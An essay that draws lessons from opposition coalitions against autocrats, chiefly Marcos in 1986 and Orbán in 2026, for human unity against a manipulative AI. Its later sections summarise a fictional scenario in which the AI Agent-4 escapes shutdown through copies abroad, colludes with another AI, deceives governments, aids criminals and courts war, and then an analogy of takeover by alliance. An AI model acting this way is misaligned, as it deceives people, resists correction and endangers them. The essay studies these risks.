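# What opposition coalitions against autocrats can teach about human unity against a manipulative AI

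## What is being compared, and what did a successful coalition look like?

An opposition coalition is a set of rival parties or groups that agree to act together against a ruler, usually behind one candidate or list. Such coalitions have sometimes removed autocrats who controlled the army, the broadcasters and the official vote count. They may offer lessons for how people with quarrels of their own could resist an artificial intelligence (AI) that exploits those quarrels to pursue its own goals. This section starts with the politics because opposition coalitions have a long historical record, while the AI problem is still mostly hypothetical.

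### Why an autocrat's opponents stay apart

An electoral authoritarian regime is a government that holds multiparty elections but tilts them so heavily that it rarely loses. Opposition parties can legally campaign and may win seats in parliament. The Philippines of the mid-1980s fits this description well. Ferdinand Marcos won the presidency in 1965, imposed martial law in 1972 and lifted it in 1981. When he next faced a serious challenger, in 1986, forty-four foreign observers followed the vote and described his advantages in the National Democratic Institute and National Republican Institute's *A Path to Democratic Renewal*. He had appointed every member of the Commission on Elections (Comelec). The government ran one of the five television stations, and his friends owned the rest. Time reported that his opponents hoped to raise $28 million, while insiders in his party expected him to spend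 at least $150 million.

A ruler like this can be unpopular and still fairly safe, because his opponents face a coordination problem. Each group would act if it expected enough others to act. Otherwise it waits, and it may be right to do so even if everyone wants the ruler gone. A party leader who withdraws in favour of a rival gives up his chance at the presidency for nothing if three other candidates stay in the race. An officer who is the only one to refuse an order goes to prison.

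Focal points and common knowledge help explain how people get out of this trap. Suppose two friends lose each other in a crowded railway station, and their phones are dead. They could wait in a hundred places, but each goes to the big clock in the main hall because each expects the other to go there. The clock is a focal point. In politics, a focal point is a date, event or line so conspicuous that people expect one another to act on it without further agreement. Now suppose the staff close the main hall and tell each friend separately to wait at the north door. Neither knows that the other has been told, so each may keep hovering near the clock. A loudspeaker announcement solves the problem because each friend hears it and can tell that the other heard it too. The new meeting place is then common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

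### The Philippines, 1985–86

Marcos's opponents were divided for most of 1985. The CIA's *The Philippine Moderate Opposition* (1985), written that November, described parties and umbrella groups that disagreed mainly over who should lead. At least seven politicians had publicly said they wanted to run for president, and the Liberal Party had just elected two rival party presidents at separate meetings. Two bodies were trying to unite the factions, one by listing possible candidates for a ticket, but the opposition had no primary system or other agreed way to choose. Further left, the National Democratic movement rejected the electoral route and later boycotted the 1986 election, as the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *The united opposition of … 1986* recalls.

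On 3 November 1985 Marcos announced a snap election, more than a year ahead of schedule. CIA analysts believed he did so partly because the opposition had failed to settle on a leader. If so, he was betting that a short campaign would catch his opponents still squabbling. But he had also given them *an election to unite around*, the first of five conditions that recur in cases like this one. The factions now had a single office to win, a polling day (7 February 1986) and a deadline for filing candidacies (midnight on 11 December), so they could no longer keep putting off the choice of a leader.

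The election law made it riskier for the opposition to split. Under *Batas Pambansa Blg. 883* (1985), opposition parties with rival candidates had to share one representative on the boards that supervised voting and counting. If they could not agree on one, Comelec, whose members Marcos had appointed, would decide which of them was the "dominant opposition party" and therefore which was represented on the boards.

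By December 1985, two contenders remained for the opposition's candidacy. Salvador Laurel, a former senator, led the United Nationalist Democratic Organization (UNIDO), the largest opposition party. Corazon Aquino had never held office. Her husband Benigno, the best-known opposition leader, was assassinated in 1983 as he returned from exile, and an independent commission held senior army officers responsible. Laurel offered to step aside only if Aquino ran under UNIDO's banner, according to his diary entry in the Philippine Diary Project, *December 7, 1985* (1985). She refused, and on 9 December he filed as a candidate himself. The next day, the Los Angeles Times warned in its editorial *Playing Into Marcos’ Hands* (1985) that Marcos might now win without needing to cheat.

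Rescuing the coalition took about a day. A mutual acquaintance shuttled between Aquino's and Laurel's houses on Wednesday. Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, saw each of them. In Papers Past's *Prelate gives guidance to anti-Marcos pair*, a church source quoted Aquino as telling Sin, "You must help me talk to Doy (Laurel)." That evening the two candidates met at the home of Aquino's sister-in-law and, by Time's account, reached agreement in twenty minutes. They refiled at about half past ten under UNIDO's name, with Aquino running for president and Laurel for vice-president.

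Laurel presented this as a sacrifice. *Flashback* (Bondoc, 2022) reprints his statement, in which he called the request painful and puzzling because he was giving way for the second time in a week. The main mediator gave a less lofty account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Opposition unites at 11th hour to challenge Marcos*. Both candidates had come to see that neither could win alone and that their donors would stop paying. The dominant opposition party would also get official, government-paid poll watchers in each of some 90,000 precincts. Laurel had asked for the premiership and about 30 percent of the ministries. The two accounts are compatible, since he gave up the top place and bargained over what he would get in return.

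The second condition is *a compromise leader*, a person or body that rivals accept as head of the coalition because they fear it less than they fear one another. Aquino fits this description better for the other hopefuls than for Laurel. CIA analysts noted that she had come through years of infighting almost untainted, and at least two of the seven had agreed to back her if she ran. Laurel was her direct competitor, and persuading him took a party label, a cardinal's intervention and a promise of office. Even then, his advisers regarded her as a dangerous novice, and many of her supporters thought he was little different from Marcos.

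An alliance like this is vulnerable to wedges, which are issues, offers or rumours used to set its members against each other. A ruler can also co-opt some opponents with posts, money or favours while excluding the rest. *Ferdinand Marcos Sr.'s Last Election Campaign (Part 2)* (Reyes, Del Mundo and Ariate, 2022) describes a 32-page memo that a team under Marcos's labour minister, Blas Ople, sent to Imelda Marcos in November 1985. The team recommended portraying the opposition's plan for a coalition government as a gift to the Communists, an obvious way to frighten the opposition's moderates. For his running mate, Marcos picked Arturo Tolentino, whom he had sacked as foreign minister months earlier and who had called on him to resign. Tolentino belonged to the ruling party, so Marcos was co-opting a critic within his own party. The choice may have backfired, since some opposition sources told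 *Time* that it helped push Aquino and Laurel together.

The third condition, *expecting attempts to divide them*, has the thinnest evidence in this case. Earlier in 1985, opposition members of the National Assembly almost unanimously refused to join a ruling-party committee on relations with the United States. CIA analysts thought Marcos hoped the offer would split them. When Aquino and Laurel made their deal, they also discussed what to do if the election never took place. After the vote, the Macau Daily Times recounts, Aquino turned down a power-sharing proposal brought by the American envoy, Philip Habib. The opposition was still not fully united. During the campaign the two camps fought each other in several provinces, and some local opposition leaders went over to Marcos.

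#### The count

The fourth condition is *a parallel count*, a tally of votes that the opposition or citizens make from polling-station results, independently of the official one. The National Citizens' Movement for Free Elections (Namfrel) had run one in the 1984 parliamentary elections, and Marcos did not want a repeat. Over the following year he put a loyalist in charge of Comelec, which then began obstructing Namfrel. He was trying to remove a condition for united resistance before people could use it.

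He only partly succeeded. Namfrel mobilised more than 500,000 volunteers in a country with over 85,000 precincts. According to the National Democratic Institute and National Republican Institute, a volunteer at each precinct was to take a signed tally form to the municipal registrar, who checked it against the official return. The volunteer then sent the figures to Manila by telex or telegraph. Namfrel later re-entered the numbers from the original forms, which let it catch transmission errors. Comelec had forced a last-minute agreement on procedure that slowed this process, but forty-eight hours after the polls closed Namfrel had results from 46.2 percent of precincts, with Aquino leading by 750,000 votes. Comelec had results from only 28.2 percent, with Marcos leading by 150,000.

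That Sunday evening, 9 February, some of Comelec's own computer technicians walked out of the official tabulation centre. The observers counted "over fifteen" of them, while Reyes and colleagues give the number as thirty-five. Their spokesperson, Linda Kapunan, said that the figures on their printouts did not match those on the public board. The head of the centre denied any manipulation and blamed a new system he had introduced the night before to speed things up, and a Comelec committee accepted his explanation. By then the technicians had given a press conference in a Manila church at half past one in the morning. Many Filipinos had already suspected fraud, but the walkout publicised the accusation, so people now knew that everyone else had also heard it from insiders.

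Namfrel's final tally covered 69 percent of precincts and gave Aquino a lead of 715,045 votes. The tally could not prove who had won nationwide, because the missing precincts were not a random sample. Officials had shut Namfrel's watchers out of four provinces, and thugs had driven volunteers away elsewhere. The tally was much better at showing that particular official figures could not be right. In Ilocos Norte, Marcos's home province, the National Assembly credited Aquino with 718 votes from 99 percent of the precincts. Namfrel had already found 1,937 votes for her in 29 percent of them. The observers judged Namfrel's figures the most reliable available. The Assembly, where Marcos had a large majority, still proclaimed him the winner on 15 February.

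#### The defections

The fifth condition is *elite defection*, in which officials, officers or allies of a ruler withdraw their support or join his opponents. Some defection began before polling day. A member of a reform movement among army officers gave the observers a confidential list of target results, which added up to a Marcos victory of 53 percent to 47, almost the same as the result later proclaimed.

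The decisive break came on 22 February, when Juan Ponce Enrile, the defence minister, and Lieutenant General Fidel Ramos announced that they no longer supported Marcos and, as UP Diliman records, recognised Aquino as the elected president. According to StuartXchange, Enrile had been polishing a speech proclaiming himself head of a ruling junta, to be given after rebel troops stormed the palace. Marcos's side discovered the plot before it could be carried out. Enrile quickly needed a new cause, and Aquino's claim to the presidency already had a large popular following.

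Sin went on Catholic radio and asked people to protect the rebels in their camps. The Martial Law Museum says about 50,000 came that night and puts the crowd at two million by the following morning, though other accounts put it in the hundreds of thousands. Meanwhile, each side was telling the army that the rest of the army had already chosen. Ramos told American television that all thirteen regional commanders had pledged their support, and he claimed the navy and the air force's strike arm in a broadcast reported at the time in Papers Past. Marcos claimed 99 percent of the military. Whatever the true numbers were, an officer choosing a side cared a great deal about what other officers would do. On 25 February Marcos took the oath for another term, and within hours he left the palace for exile in Hawaii. Aquino became president the same day, and by November her defence minister, Enrile,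 was plotting against her.

Five conditions occurred together in this story, but that doesn't show that they brought Marcos down. He was also seriously ill, and the economy had been shrinking for years. We would need to compare many elections to learn whether unity defeats strong autocrats or mostly defeats those who are already weak.

### The other opponent

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The term includes mundane cases, such as a program that learns to pass its tests without doing the task, but the comparison with Marcos concerns a system that can plan over long periods, has goals people would try to block if they understood them, and benefits from keeping those people divided. It persuades people, perhaps with a different argument for each listener, and deceives them about its own aims or a rival group's intentions. It also offers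 one company or country money, knowledge or protection on terms that exclude others. Published scenarios describe this in some detail, but these are ordinary political tactics, and Marcos's campaign used versions of all of them.

How much trouble such a system could cause depends on how much power it already has. It is useful to distinguish three stages of power. These are a working division rather than an established scale, and a real system might be at different stages in different places.

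At the stage of *influence*, the AI has people's attention but little power. They ask for its advice and may act on it. Its operators can still switch it off, and it can get something done in the world only if a person agrees to do it.

At the stage of *dependence*, people and institutions rely on the AI, with banks, hospitals and ministries running their daily work through it. They can still switch it off, but doing so hurts them, and a firm or government that gives it up alone may fall behind competitors that keep it. Each might be willing to stop if the others did, the same coordination problem Laurel and Aquino faced.

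At the stage of *force*, the AI controls weapons, or people who will use them for it, and can punish those who resist. Marcos was at this stage throughout.

Even there, an AI would differ from an autocrat in at least four ways:

- An autocrat already rules. Marcos had been president for twenty years, and his opponents did not need to be told that he existed or what he wanted. An AI might hold no office at all, and people might disagree about whether they had an opponent.
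- An autocrat of this type chooses to hold elections. Marcos himself picked the date around which his rivals united. An AI would have no evident reason to give people one.
- An autocrat needs people to enforce his orders. Technicians had to enter the false totals and soldiers had to move against the crowds, and some of them refused. An AI might need fewer such people, or eventually none.
- An autocrat cannot be copied. When Marcos flew to Hawaii there was no second Marcos in the palace. Software can run in many places at once, so shutting down one copy might leave others at work.

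## Does unity defeat autocrats, or do oppositions unite when autocrats are already weak?

The fall of Marcos can't show whether unity beats strong rulers, but political scientists have compared many elections that rulers tilted in their own favor. United oppositions win more often, though it is much harder to establish that unity is why they win.

### What coalitions seem to achieve

*Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* (Howard and Roessler, 2006) examines elections in which the opposition can compete even though the incumbent uses coercion, intimidation and fraud. Such elections occasionally end in what Howard and Roessler call a "liberalizing electoral outcome", which often brings in a government considerably less authoritarian than the last one. To explain these outcomes, they compared countries statistically, then examined Kenya in detail, and singled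 out the decision of opposition leaders to form a coalition and mount a credible challenge. In a working-paper version, they credited the coalition with more explanatory power than the structural and institutional factors scholars of democratisation usually invoke.

If they are right, this is good news for oppositions, because party leaders can stop running against each other before the next election, while they can't do much about their country's economy or constitution in that time.

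A liberalizing outcome, though, combines two events: the opposition takes office, and the country becomes more democratic. Wahman (2012), in *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election*, separated the two, using 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries between 1973 and 2004. Coalitions made a change of government more likely. The gain in democracy was short-lived and depended on the opposition winning. Wahman explains in his dissertation, *Uniting Against Autocrats* (2012), that democracy indices tend to rise when an election changes the government, so much of that gain may have been an artefact of measurement.

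Kenya is Wahman's main example of a victory that did not last. In 2002 a coalition of regional and ethnic parties ended decades of rule by a single party. It broke up in 2005, before a referendum on a new constitution, and the next election brought serious irregularities and unprecedented ethnic violence. Wahman explains such disappointments by how parties' interests change. They want fair elections while in opposition, if only because these help them win, but they benefit from the unfair rules once they govern.

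More recent research suggests the same. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) cites a study of democracies that fell to autocrats and then recovered. Over the last thirty years, 90 percent of them had another autocratic episode within five years.

### The selection problem

Wahman also found that coalitions were more common where the incumbent was weak and the opposition thought it could win. This selection problem makes it hard to tell how much coalitions themselves help oppositions win, because elections with coalitions differ from elections without them in other ways that also affect who wins.

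Party leaders have good reasons to behave like this. Kenyan parties mostly represent ethnic groups, and a leader who stays in a hopeless presidential race can still confirm himself as his group's champion and help his party win local seats. Backing a rival means giving up some of that, which makes sense only if the rival has a real chance of winning and he trusts the rival to share power afterwards. Laurel would have had no reason to bargain over ministries if Aquino had been certain to lose.

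A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead us. Suppose there are 100 elections, 50 against weak rulers and 50 against strong ones. Weak rulers lose 60 percent of the time and strong rulers 10 percent, whether or not the opposition unites, so unity has no effect. But opposition leaders can tell which rulers are weak, so they unite in 40 of the elections against weak rulers and 10 of those against strong ones.

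| | Against weak rulers | Against strong rulers | All elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| United opposition | 24 wins in 40 | 1 win in 10 | 25 wins in 50 (50%) |
| Divided opposition | 6 wins in 10 | 4 wins in 40 | 10 wins in 50 (20%) |

The last column is misleading on its own because it makes a coalition appear to more than double the chance of victory. The first two columns are needed to correct this, but to fill them in, a researcher has to measure each ruler's weakness before the vote. Opposition leaders may be judging that weakness from private polls or the grumbling of officials, which are unlikely to appear in a dataset.

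In Wahman's account, weak incumbents encourage coalitions, and coalitions also help to beat incumbents. He leaves open how much of the gap each effect explains.

### Broad coalitions, partial ones and none

Real elections show almost the same gap as the made-up example. *Bet on Big-Tent Opposition Electoral Coalitions to Defeat Democratic Backsliding* (Feldman and McCoy, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, covers all 448 elections for a head of state or government between 2013 and mid-2023. In 80 of them, the opposition faced a leader or party that had eroded democracy while in office. Oppositions that formed a full coalition won 50 percent of these elections, and those that formed none won 23 percent. To count as a coalition, an alliance had to include a significant share of the opposition and be unusual in some way, for example because its members had been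 hostile to each other.

The resemblance to the made-up example shows only that a gap of this size could arise even if unity didn't help. Feldman and McCoy also found some evidence of selection in the other direction. Oppositions formed full coalitions in a third of the elections where democracy had eroded severely, but in only about a tenth of those where the erosion was mild. If oppositions tend to unite when their odds are already bad, the raw gap understates how much unity helps them.

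Feldman and McCoy also looked separately at countries with mild or moderate erosion, where broad coalitions won about three times as often as oppositions without one. This comes closer to comparing like with like, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily. They measured erosion by the fall in an index of liberal democracy, which covers things like civil liberties and the independence of judges, and rulers who do similar damage to these can differ widely in popularity. Splitting eighty elections by strategy and severity also leaves few in each group.

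Wahman attributes opposition unity to hope, while Feldman and McCoy attribute it to alarm. Both explanations could be right. Feldman and McCoy suggest that unlikely partners come together when they see the next election as their last good chance to win, which requires both hope and alarm.

Partial coalitions did worst, winning 13 percent of the time, but this doesn't show that a partial coalition is worse than none. Oppositions formed them in a third of the elections with severe erosion, and oppositions lost every election with severe erosion, whatever their strategy. Those elections were in Belarus, Hungary, Tunisia, Turkey and Venezuela. Severe erosion doesn't guarantee defeat, however. Poland's opposition won in October 2023, shortly after the data end, with a formal pact for the senate and a coalition in the lower house that formed only after the vote. Hungary's opposition won in 2026.

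### The cost of nearly winning

A coalition that loses may leave its members worse off. In *When you come at the king*, Samet (2024) examined what happens after a "nearly stunning election", in which an opposition comes very close to winning power but fails. The data, described in *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a brief from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, cover 286 elections between 1990 and 2022 in countries where the same leader or party had ruled for at least ten years. Oppositions formed coalitions in 58 of these elections, and only 28 elections led to a change of government. Coalitions won a median of 36 percent of the vote, compared with 13 percent for individual parties.

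Samet then looked at the elections that the ruler survived. Moderately strong opposition results tended to coincide with some democratic improvement, but as the opposition's share approached 50 percent, democracy declined sharply in the following years. Samet's explanation is that an election shows the ruler how popular his opponents are. A ruler who has nearly lost has a reason to crack down and, since he is still in office, the means. The results were weaker for repression and electoral fraud taken separately, perhaps because rulers have other tools, such as keeping opponents off state media.

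In Cambodia, the two largest opposition parties merged before the 2013 election. The prime minister, Hun Sen, was confident enough to pardon one of their leaders, Sam Rainsy, and invite him back from exile. The strongest opposition party had won only 22 percent in the previous election, but the merged party won around 45 percent. It alleged fraud and refused to take its seats. Hun Sen responded to protests with violence but also made concessions, including a reform of the election commission, so for a while the near-win seemed to have helped the opposition.

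By 2015 Hun Sen had withdrawn Rainsy's pardon, and his bodyguards had beaten opposition lawmakers in public. A survey his government commissioned found that the opposition had become more popular since 2013, and it did well again in the 2017 local elections. The government then arrested or exiled the opposition's leaders and dissolved their party, so Hun Sen faced no serious challenger in 2018.

The selection problem applies here too. A ruler who nearly loses was probably in trouble already, and he might have cracked down even if the opposition had been divided. The order of events in Cambodia makes Samet's explanation more plausible, since the harshest measures followed new evidence of the opposition's strength. But Samet doesn't advise oppositions to stay divided. They also couldn't aim for a safe, moderately good result, since no party can plan its vote share that precisely.

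Aquino's coalition was in a similar position in February 1986. According to the official count, it did very well but lost. It might have faced a crackdown too if part of the army had not turned against Marcos.

### Hungary, 2022 and 2026

In 2022, opponents of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, whose Fidesz party had governed since 2010, ran as a broad alliance and lost badly. A single new party beat him in 2026.

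The 2022 alliance brought together six parties, including the left-liberal Democratic Coalition (DK) and the formerly far-right Jobbik. According to Şar and Musil (2026), in *Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone*, the alliance's primary to choose a candidate for prime minister made its quarrels worse. The two mayors who came second and third in the first round agreed that one of them should withdraw to help defeat the front-runner, but they argued over which one until days before the runoff. Péter Márki-Zay, who had come third, eventually won the nomination. During the campaign he suggested that Hungary could send military support to Ukraine, which helped Orbán, who was promising to keep the country out of the war. Many of Jobbik's rural and right-wing voters would not support an alliance with DK and switched to Our Homeland, a far-right splinter party.

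The 2022 figures below come from a near-final count published by the Robert Schuman Foundation, and the 2026 figures come from Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). The turnout figures come from *Parliamentary Elections in Hungary* (2026), published by KSH, the national statistical office.

| | April 2022 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main challenger | United for Hungary (six parties) | Tisza (one party) |
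| Challenger's share of the vote | 35.0% | 53.2% |
| Fidesz and its junior partner's share | 53.1% | 38.6% |
| Challenger's seats, of 199 | 56 | 141 |
| Fidesz and its junior partner's seats | 135 | 52 |
| Turnout | 70.2% | 79.6% |

More unity would not have defeated Orbán in 2022. Even if everyone who voted for a smaller party had backed the alliance, it would have trailed Fidesz by about six points. A pact can stop rivals from splitting their votes, but Orbán's opponents had too few votes even combined.

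By 2026 Orbán was much weaker. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's observers, lists economic stagnation, exceptionally high inflation, falling living standards and worsening public services. Elections had not become fairer. ODIHR's *Hungary Parliamentary Elections and Referendum 3 April 2022* (2022) noted "the absence of a level playing field". Since then, parliament had redrawn constituency boundaries and abolished campaign spending limits, and the 2026 campaign added AI-made propaganda to the usual disinformation. This looks a lot like Wahman's pattern, in which oppositions unite and win against rulers who are already in trouble.

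A scandal also gave the opposition a new leader. In early 2024 Hungarians learned that their president had pardoned an orphanage official who had covered up his superior's sexual abuse of children. Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider, left the party over it and joined Tisza, then a small new party. He left two years before the election and became the challenger himself, whereas Enrile and Ramos in the Philippines had defected at the last moment and recognised an existing opposition leader. Sri Lanka in 2015 is a closer parallel. Feldman and McCoy recount how the health minister, Maithripala Sirisena, left the ruling party and defeated the president, although he led a broad coalition.

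Magyar refused to work with the old opposition parties and dismissed DK as the "blue Fidesz". Şar and Musil argue that this deprived Orbán of his favourite target. DK was the party of Ferenc Gyurcsány, a former prime minister. In 2006 he had admitted to a closed party meeting that his party had been lying to the country, and the admission leaked. Magyar also took conservative positions on migration, so former Fidesz voters could support him without feeling they had joined the left. His supporters set up local groups, called Tisza Islands, in parts of the country that the old opposition had never reached. That mattered because the 2022 alliance had won 16 of Budapest's 18 constituencies but only two elsewhere, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Orbán’s Fidesz-KDNP Steamrollers to 4th Consecutive Supermajority*.

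### United voters or united parties?

Şar and Musil argue that the broad alliance of 2022 was inclusive only at the level of party leaders, and that many ordinary voters disliked the bargains those leaders struck. They think Tisza did better because voters gathered behind one party that looked able to govern.

They find a similar pattern in Turkey. A broad coalition lost to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in 2023, after quarrelling over its candidate and producing a policy document with 2,000 goals. The next year, the Republican People's Party (CHP) won the nationwide local elections almost entirely on its own. It had sought a deal with at least one other party but was turned down, and in most places every major opposition party ran its own candidates, which would normally split the vote. But many opposition voters concluded that only the CHP could beat Erdoğan's party and moved to it.

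These voters also had to coordinate, since each wanted to back whichever challenger the others were backing. But they could do so without any leader giving up his ambitions, as long as they could all see which party was ahead. In Hungary, Tisza had emerged as the main challenger by the 2024 European Parliament elections, which probably made it a focal point.

I think Şar and Musil are right that a pact achieves little if voters won't follow it, but I am less convinced that Hungary shows parties can do without cooperation. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *How Fidesz Lost* (2026), other opposition parties stepped back in 2026 to avoid splitting the anti-Fidesz vote. Only five parties or alliances registered national lists, the lowest number since 1990 according to Hispán. The Atlantic Council's *Magyar's victory in Hungary should be studied by other opposition movements* even presents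 the result as a lesson in putting internal divisions aside. Stepping back is also a form of cooperation, and it doesn't require parties to agree on a programme or share out ministries. Voters then largely passed over the small parties that stayed in the race, including DK and a satirical party. All the parties outside the top three won less than 3 percent between them.

Hungary's electoral law also favoured this kind of unity. A single party needed 5 percent of the vote to win seats from its national list, while an alliance of three or more needed 15 percent. Most seats went to whoever came first in each constituency, and a compensation mechanism also helped the largest party. These rules had benefited Fidesz for years, and in 2026 they gave Tisza 71 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote.

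Feldman and McCoy looked for alliances between parties, so they would probably have classed Hungary in 2026 as an election without a coalition. Some of the "divided" oppositions that won in their cross-country data may also have had united voters.

After these breakthroughs, Orbán conceded, but Erdoğan still held national power, and the Turkish authorities have removed 22 CHP mayors from office since March 2024. The best known, Istanbul's Ekrem İmamoğlu, has been in prison since March 2025. This is roughly what Samet would predict for an opposition that does very well without taking power, even though the CHP had no formal coalition. Şar and Musil attribute the contrast partly to the European Union. Orbán risked court cases and the loss of EU funds if he broke the rules too openly, while Erdoğan had much less to fear from outside.

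### What follows for resistance to an AI

None of these researchers was writing about AI, so the rest of this section is my own inference from their work.

The first implication is that we should not expect too much from unity. If people unite against a misaligned AI and stop it, they may have succeeded largely because it was still easy to stop. Its operators can switch it off without a broad alliance at the stage of influence, and an alliance may come too late at the stage of force. Unity probably matters most at the stage of dependence, between these two, when no company or government wants to bear the losses from a shutdown alone.

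Uniting in time may be harder against an AI than against an autocrat. People's alarm would probably grow as an AI became more powerful, while their chances of stopping it fell. Feldman and McCoy found that oppositions often unite only after the damage is severe. Rival companies or governments that waited for an equally clear warning about an AI could miss their chance to stop it. Hungarians could also see Orbán's weakness in prices and scandals, but an AI's opponents might have no comparable way to judge its strength.

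Samet's work suggests that a failed attempt could leave the governments worse off. If several governments tried to shut down an AI and failed, it could learn which of them were willing to act together and how. It would then have a reason to weaken them. Whether it could do so would depend on its power. At the stage of influence, it might be able to do little more than spread distrust among them, while at the stage of dependence it could offer better terms to those that had stayed out. The governments might also weaken their own alliance. After the defeats in Hungary and Turkey, the alliance partners blamed one another in public, and many voters and politicians lost faith in the idea of opposition unity.

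This is a reason to ask whether a coalition's members are able to stop an AI before asking how many members there are. If a handful of companies control every computer on which an AI runs, their agreement could be enough to stop it, whereas an agreement among a hundred governments with no access to those computers could do little more than warn the AI. This doesn't justify waiting, since an AI that is gaining power may be harder to stop next year.

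## How could an AI turn human rivalries to its advantage?

Governments that wanted to stop an AI would have to compete with it for allies, since the AI could make its own offers to any country that had doubts. People who worry about this tend to picture a conflict among humans in which an AI advises one side and slowly takes it over, rather than a conflict between humans and machines.

Nobody has seen an AI turn human rivalries to its advantage. The case that one could rests on hypothetical scenarios, historical analogies, and experiments on systems weaker than those in the scenarios. It doesn't depend on machines having feelings or ambitions like ours. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat. Developers train these systems to pursue increasingly complex strategies, and a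 strategy can work whether or not the system using it is conscious.

### A condemned AI looks for allies

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes the politics step by step in a fictional scenario written to test a line of reasoning. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group, a nonprofit, has since proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The scenario reworks the group's earlier story, *AI 2027*. The main changes are that several American companies are now close together in the AI race and that the misaligned AI resists when its makers shut it down. The scenario is set in 2027, which was never the group's median forecast, but the author thinks many of the events would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035.

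In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI whose long-term goals conflict with those of its makers. Staff grow suspicious and write a memo, which someone leaks to the press. The government then has Agent-4 and a competitor's AI, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3 is trustworthy, but the results leave human experts unsure. The president decides that an AI can't keep running if it is more likely than not misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

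Copies of Agent-4 survive abroad. China's leading AI has already become Agent-4's secret partner, and it nudges Chinese experts to doubt the American test results. Chinese leaders already think that the United States wants to dominate the world, so they readily believe that the Americans got rid of Agent-4 for refusing to help.

Agent-4 then tells the same story to political leaders in several dozen other countries. It concedes that they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less. It warns that the Americans are less than a year from an AI that would let them rule everyone else. It says that a country that runs Agent-4 in its own data centres could catch up, watch everything the AI does and shut it down if it misbehaves, while countries that decline will fall behind those that accept. It also tells leaders who seem receptive that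 it could be useful to them personally.

Much of this message would work even on a reader who suspected the sender, because it relies on what leaders already think of Washington and what they expect other governments to do. Each leader might prefer a world in which nobody hosted Agent-4 but not want to be the one who abstains. The personal offer is co-optation, and a leader might take it even if it were bad for his country.

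The United States responds by threatening public condemnation, the expulsion of diplomats and trade restrictions against any government that harbours Agent-4. Governments that cooperate will share 15 percent of America's AI computing power and get a better version of Elara-3 than the public has. In return, American auditors will inspect their large data centres for traces of Agent-4. The United States will also open its own data centres to foreign inspectors. Its closest allies, including Japan, Germany and France, will get seats on the committee that oversees American AI, with votes on some high-stakes decisions.

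The close allies and a number of other countries accept quickly. But more than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspection terms and begin using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. They have some reason to object, because borrowed computing power would leave them dependent on the United States, which hasn't promised them access to later, better models. The United States is a poor compromise leader for the coalition it is trying to lead, because the potential members fear it more than they fear the AI.

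Agent-4 then secretly helps criminals and hackers. Governments that use Agent-4 against them see crime fall, so they come to rely on it. It also spreads anti-American stories through thousands of fake accounts. As war begins to look likely, many governments put it in charge of targeting drones and missiles. Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, "much of which hinges upon their ability to turn humans against each other".

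That figure is part of the story, and the author gives no calculation for it, but it shows how he sees the threat. The AIs have weapons, host governments and each other's help, and they still expect to lose unless people fight among themselves.

### The war that doesn't happen

In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls this self-defence against runaway AI progress, and Russia and China warn that they might respond to further progress with nuclear weapons. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats and press on. Instead the United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there. The two AIs had hoped for an escalation that would cripple society's defences, but they now judge it unlikely, so they open negotiations.

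Restraint prevents the war they want, but it comes about because Elara-3 persuades the Americans to negotiate. That is not very comforting, because it means the humans need a highly capable AI that really is on their side. Such an AI is easier to get in this scenario, which assumes that aligning AI is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*.

Agent-4 also isn't defeated. The three AIs agree that Elara-3 can have the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, while the other two take the remaining three quarters. The White House knows about the deal. Agent-4's hosts hear only about an arms-control treaty, and the official story becomes that people exaggerated the danger from Agent-4. Several of the governments that trusted the two misaligned AIs later fall, and learn too late that the AIs betrayed them.

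The author explicitly assumes that AI persuasion and manipulation play a larger role than in the earlier story, so the scenario can't be evidence that such persuasion would work. It is more useful for checking whether one step would plausibly lead to the next.

The most important step is the decision by a dozen governments to run a program that Washington has publicly condemned. This is more believable because they start small, so no government has to decide all at once to hand over its missiles. But India and Pakistan are both hosts, and each would have good reason to wonder what Agent-4 was telling the other. The scenario never addresses this. An AI that benefits from rivalries may find it hard to serve both rivals unless each is confident that its own copy is loyal.

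The inspections are another weak point. The author is very unsure whether inspectors could reliably detect Agent-4, and thinks they might have to check everything a data centre does, which presumably even more countries would refuse.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, says the sequence of events feels a bit too fast and too optimistic. He still takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises, where people act out a crisis. He can also imagine the United States racing on and winning, or a third world war. The author is unsure whether the final deal would hold, and wrote the version in which it does largely because that was easier to model.

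### Conquest by alliance

Kokotajlo had been thinking about allies for some years. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) argues against the idea that an AI with few resources would need godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world, using three conquests of the early sixteenth century as counterexamples.

| | Cortés, Mexico | Pizarro, Peru | Afonso, Indian Ocean |
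|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| European force | About 500 at the landing | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Strategic ports |
| Local help | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Some Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Allies gained from local conflicts |
| Plague or civil war | Smallpox during the war | Both under way when he arrived | Neither played a part |

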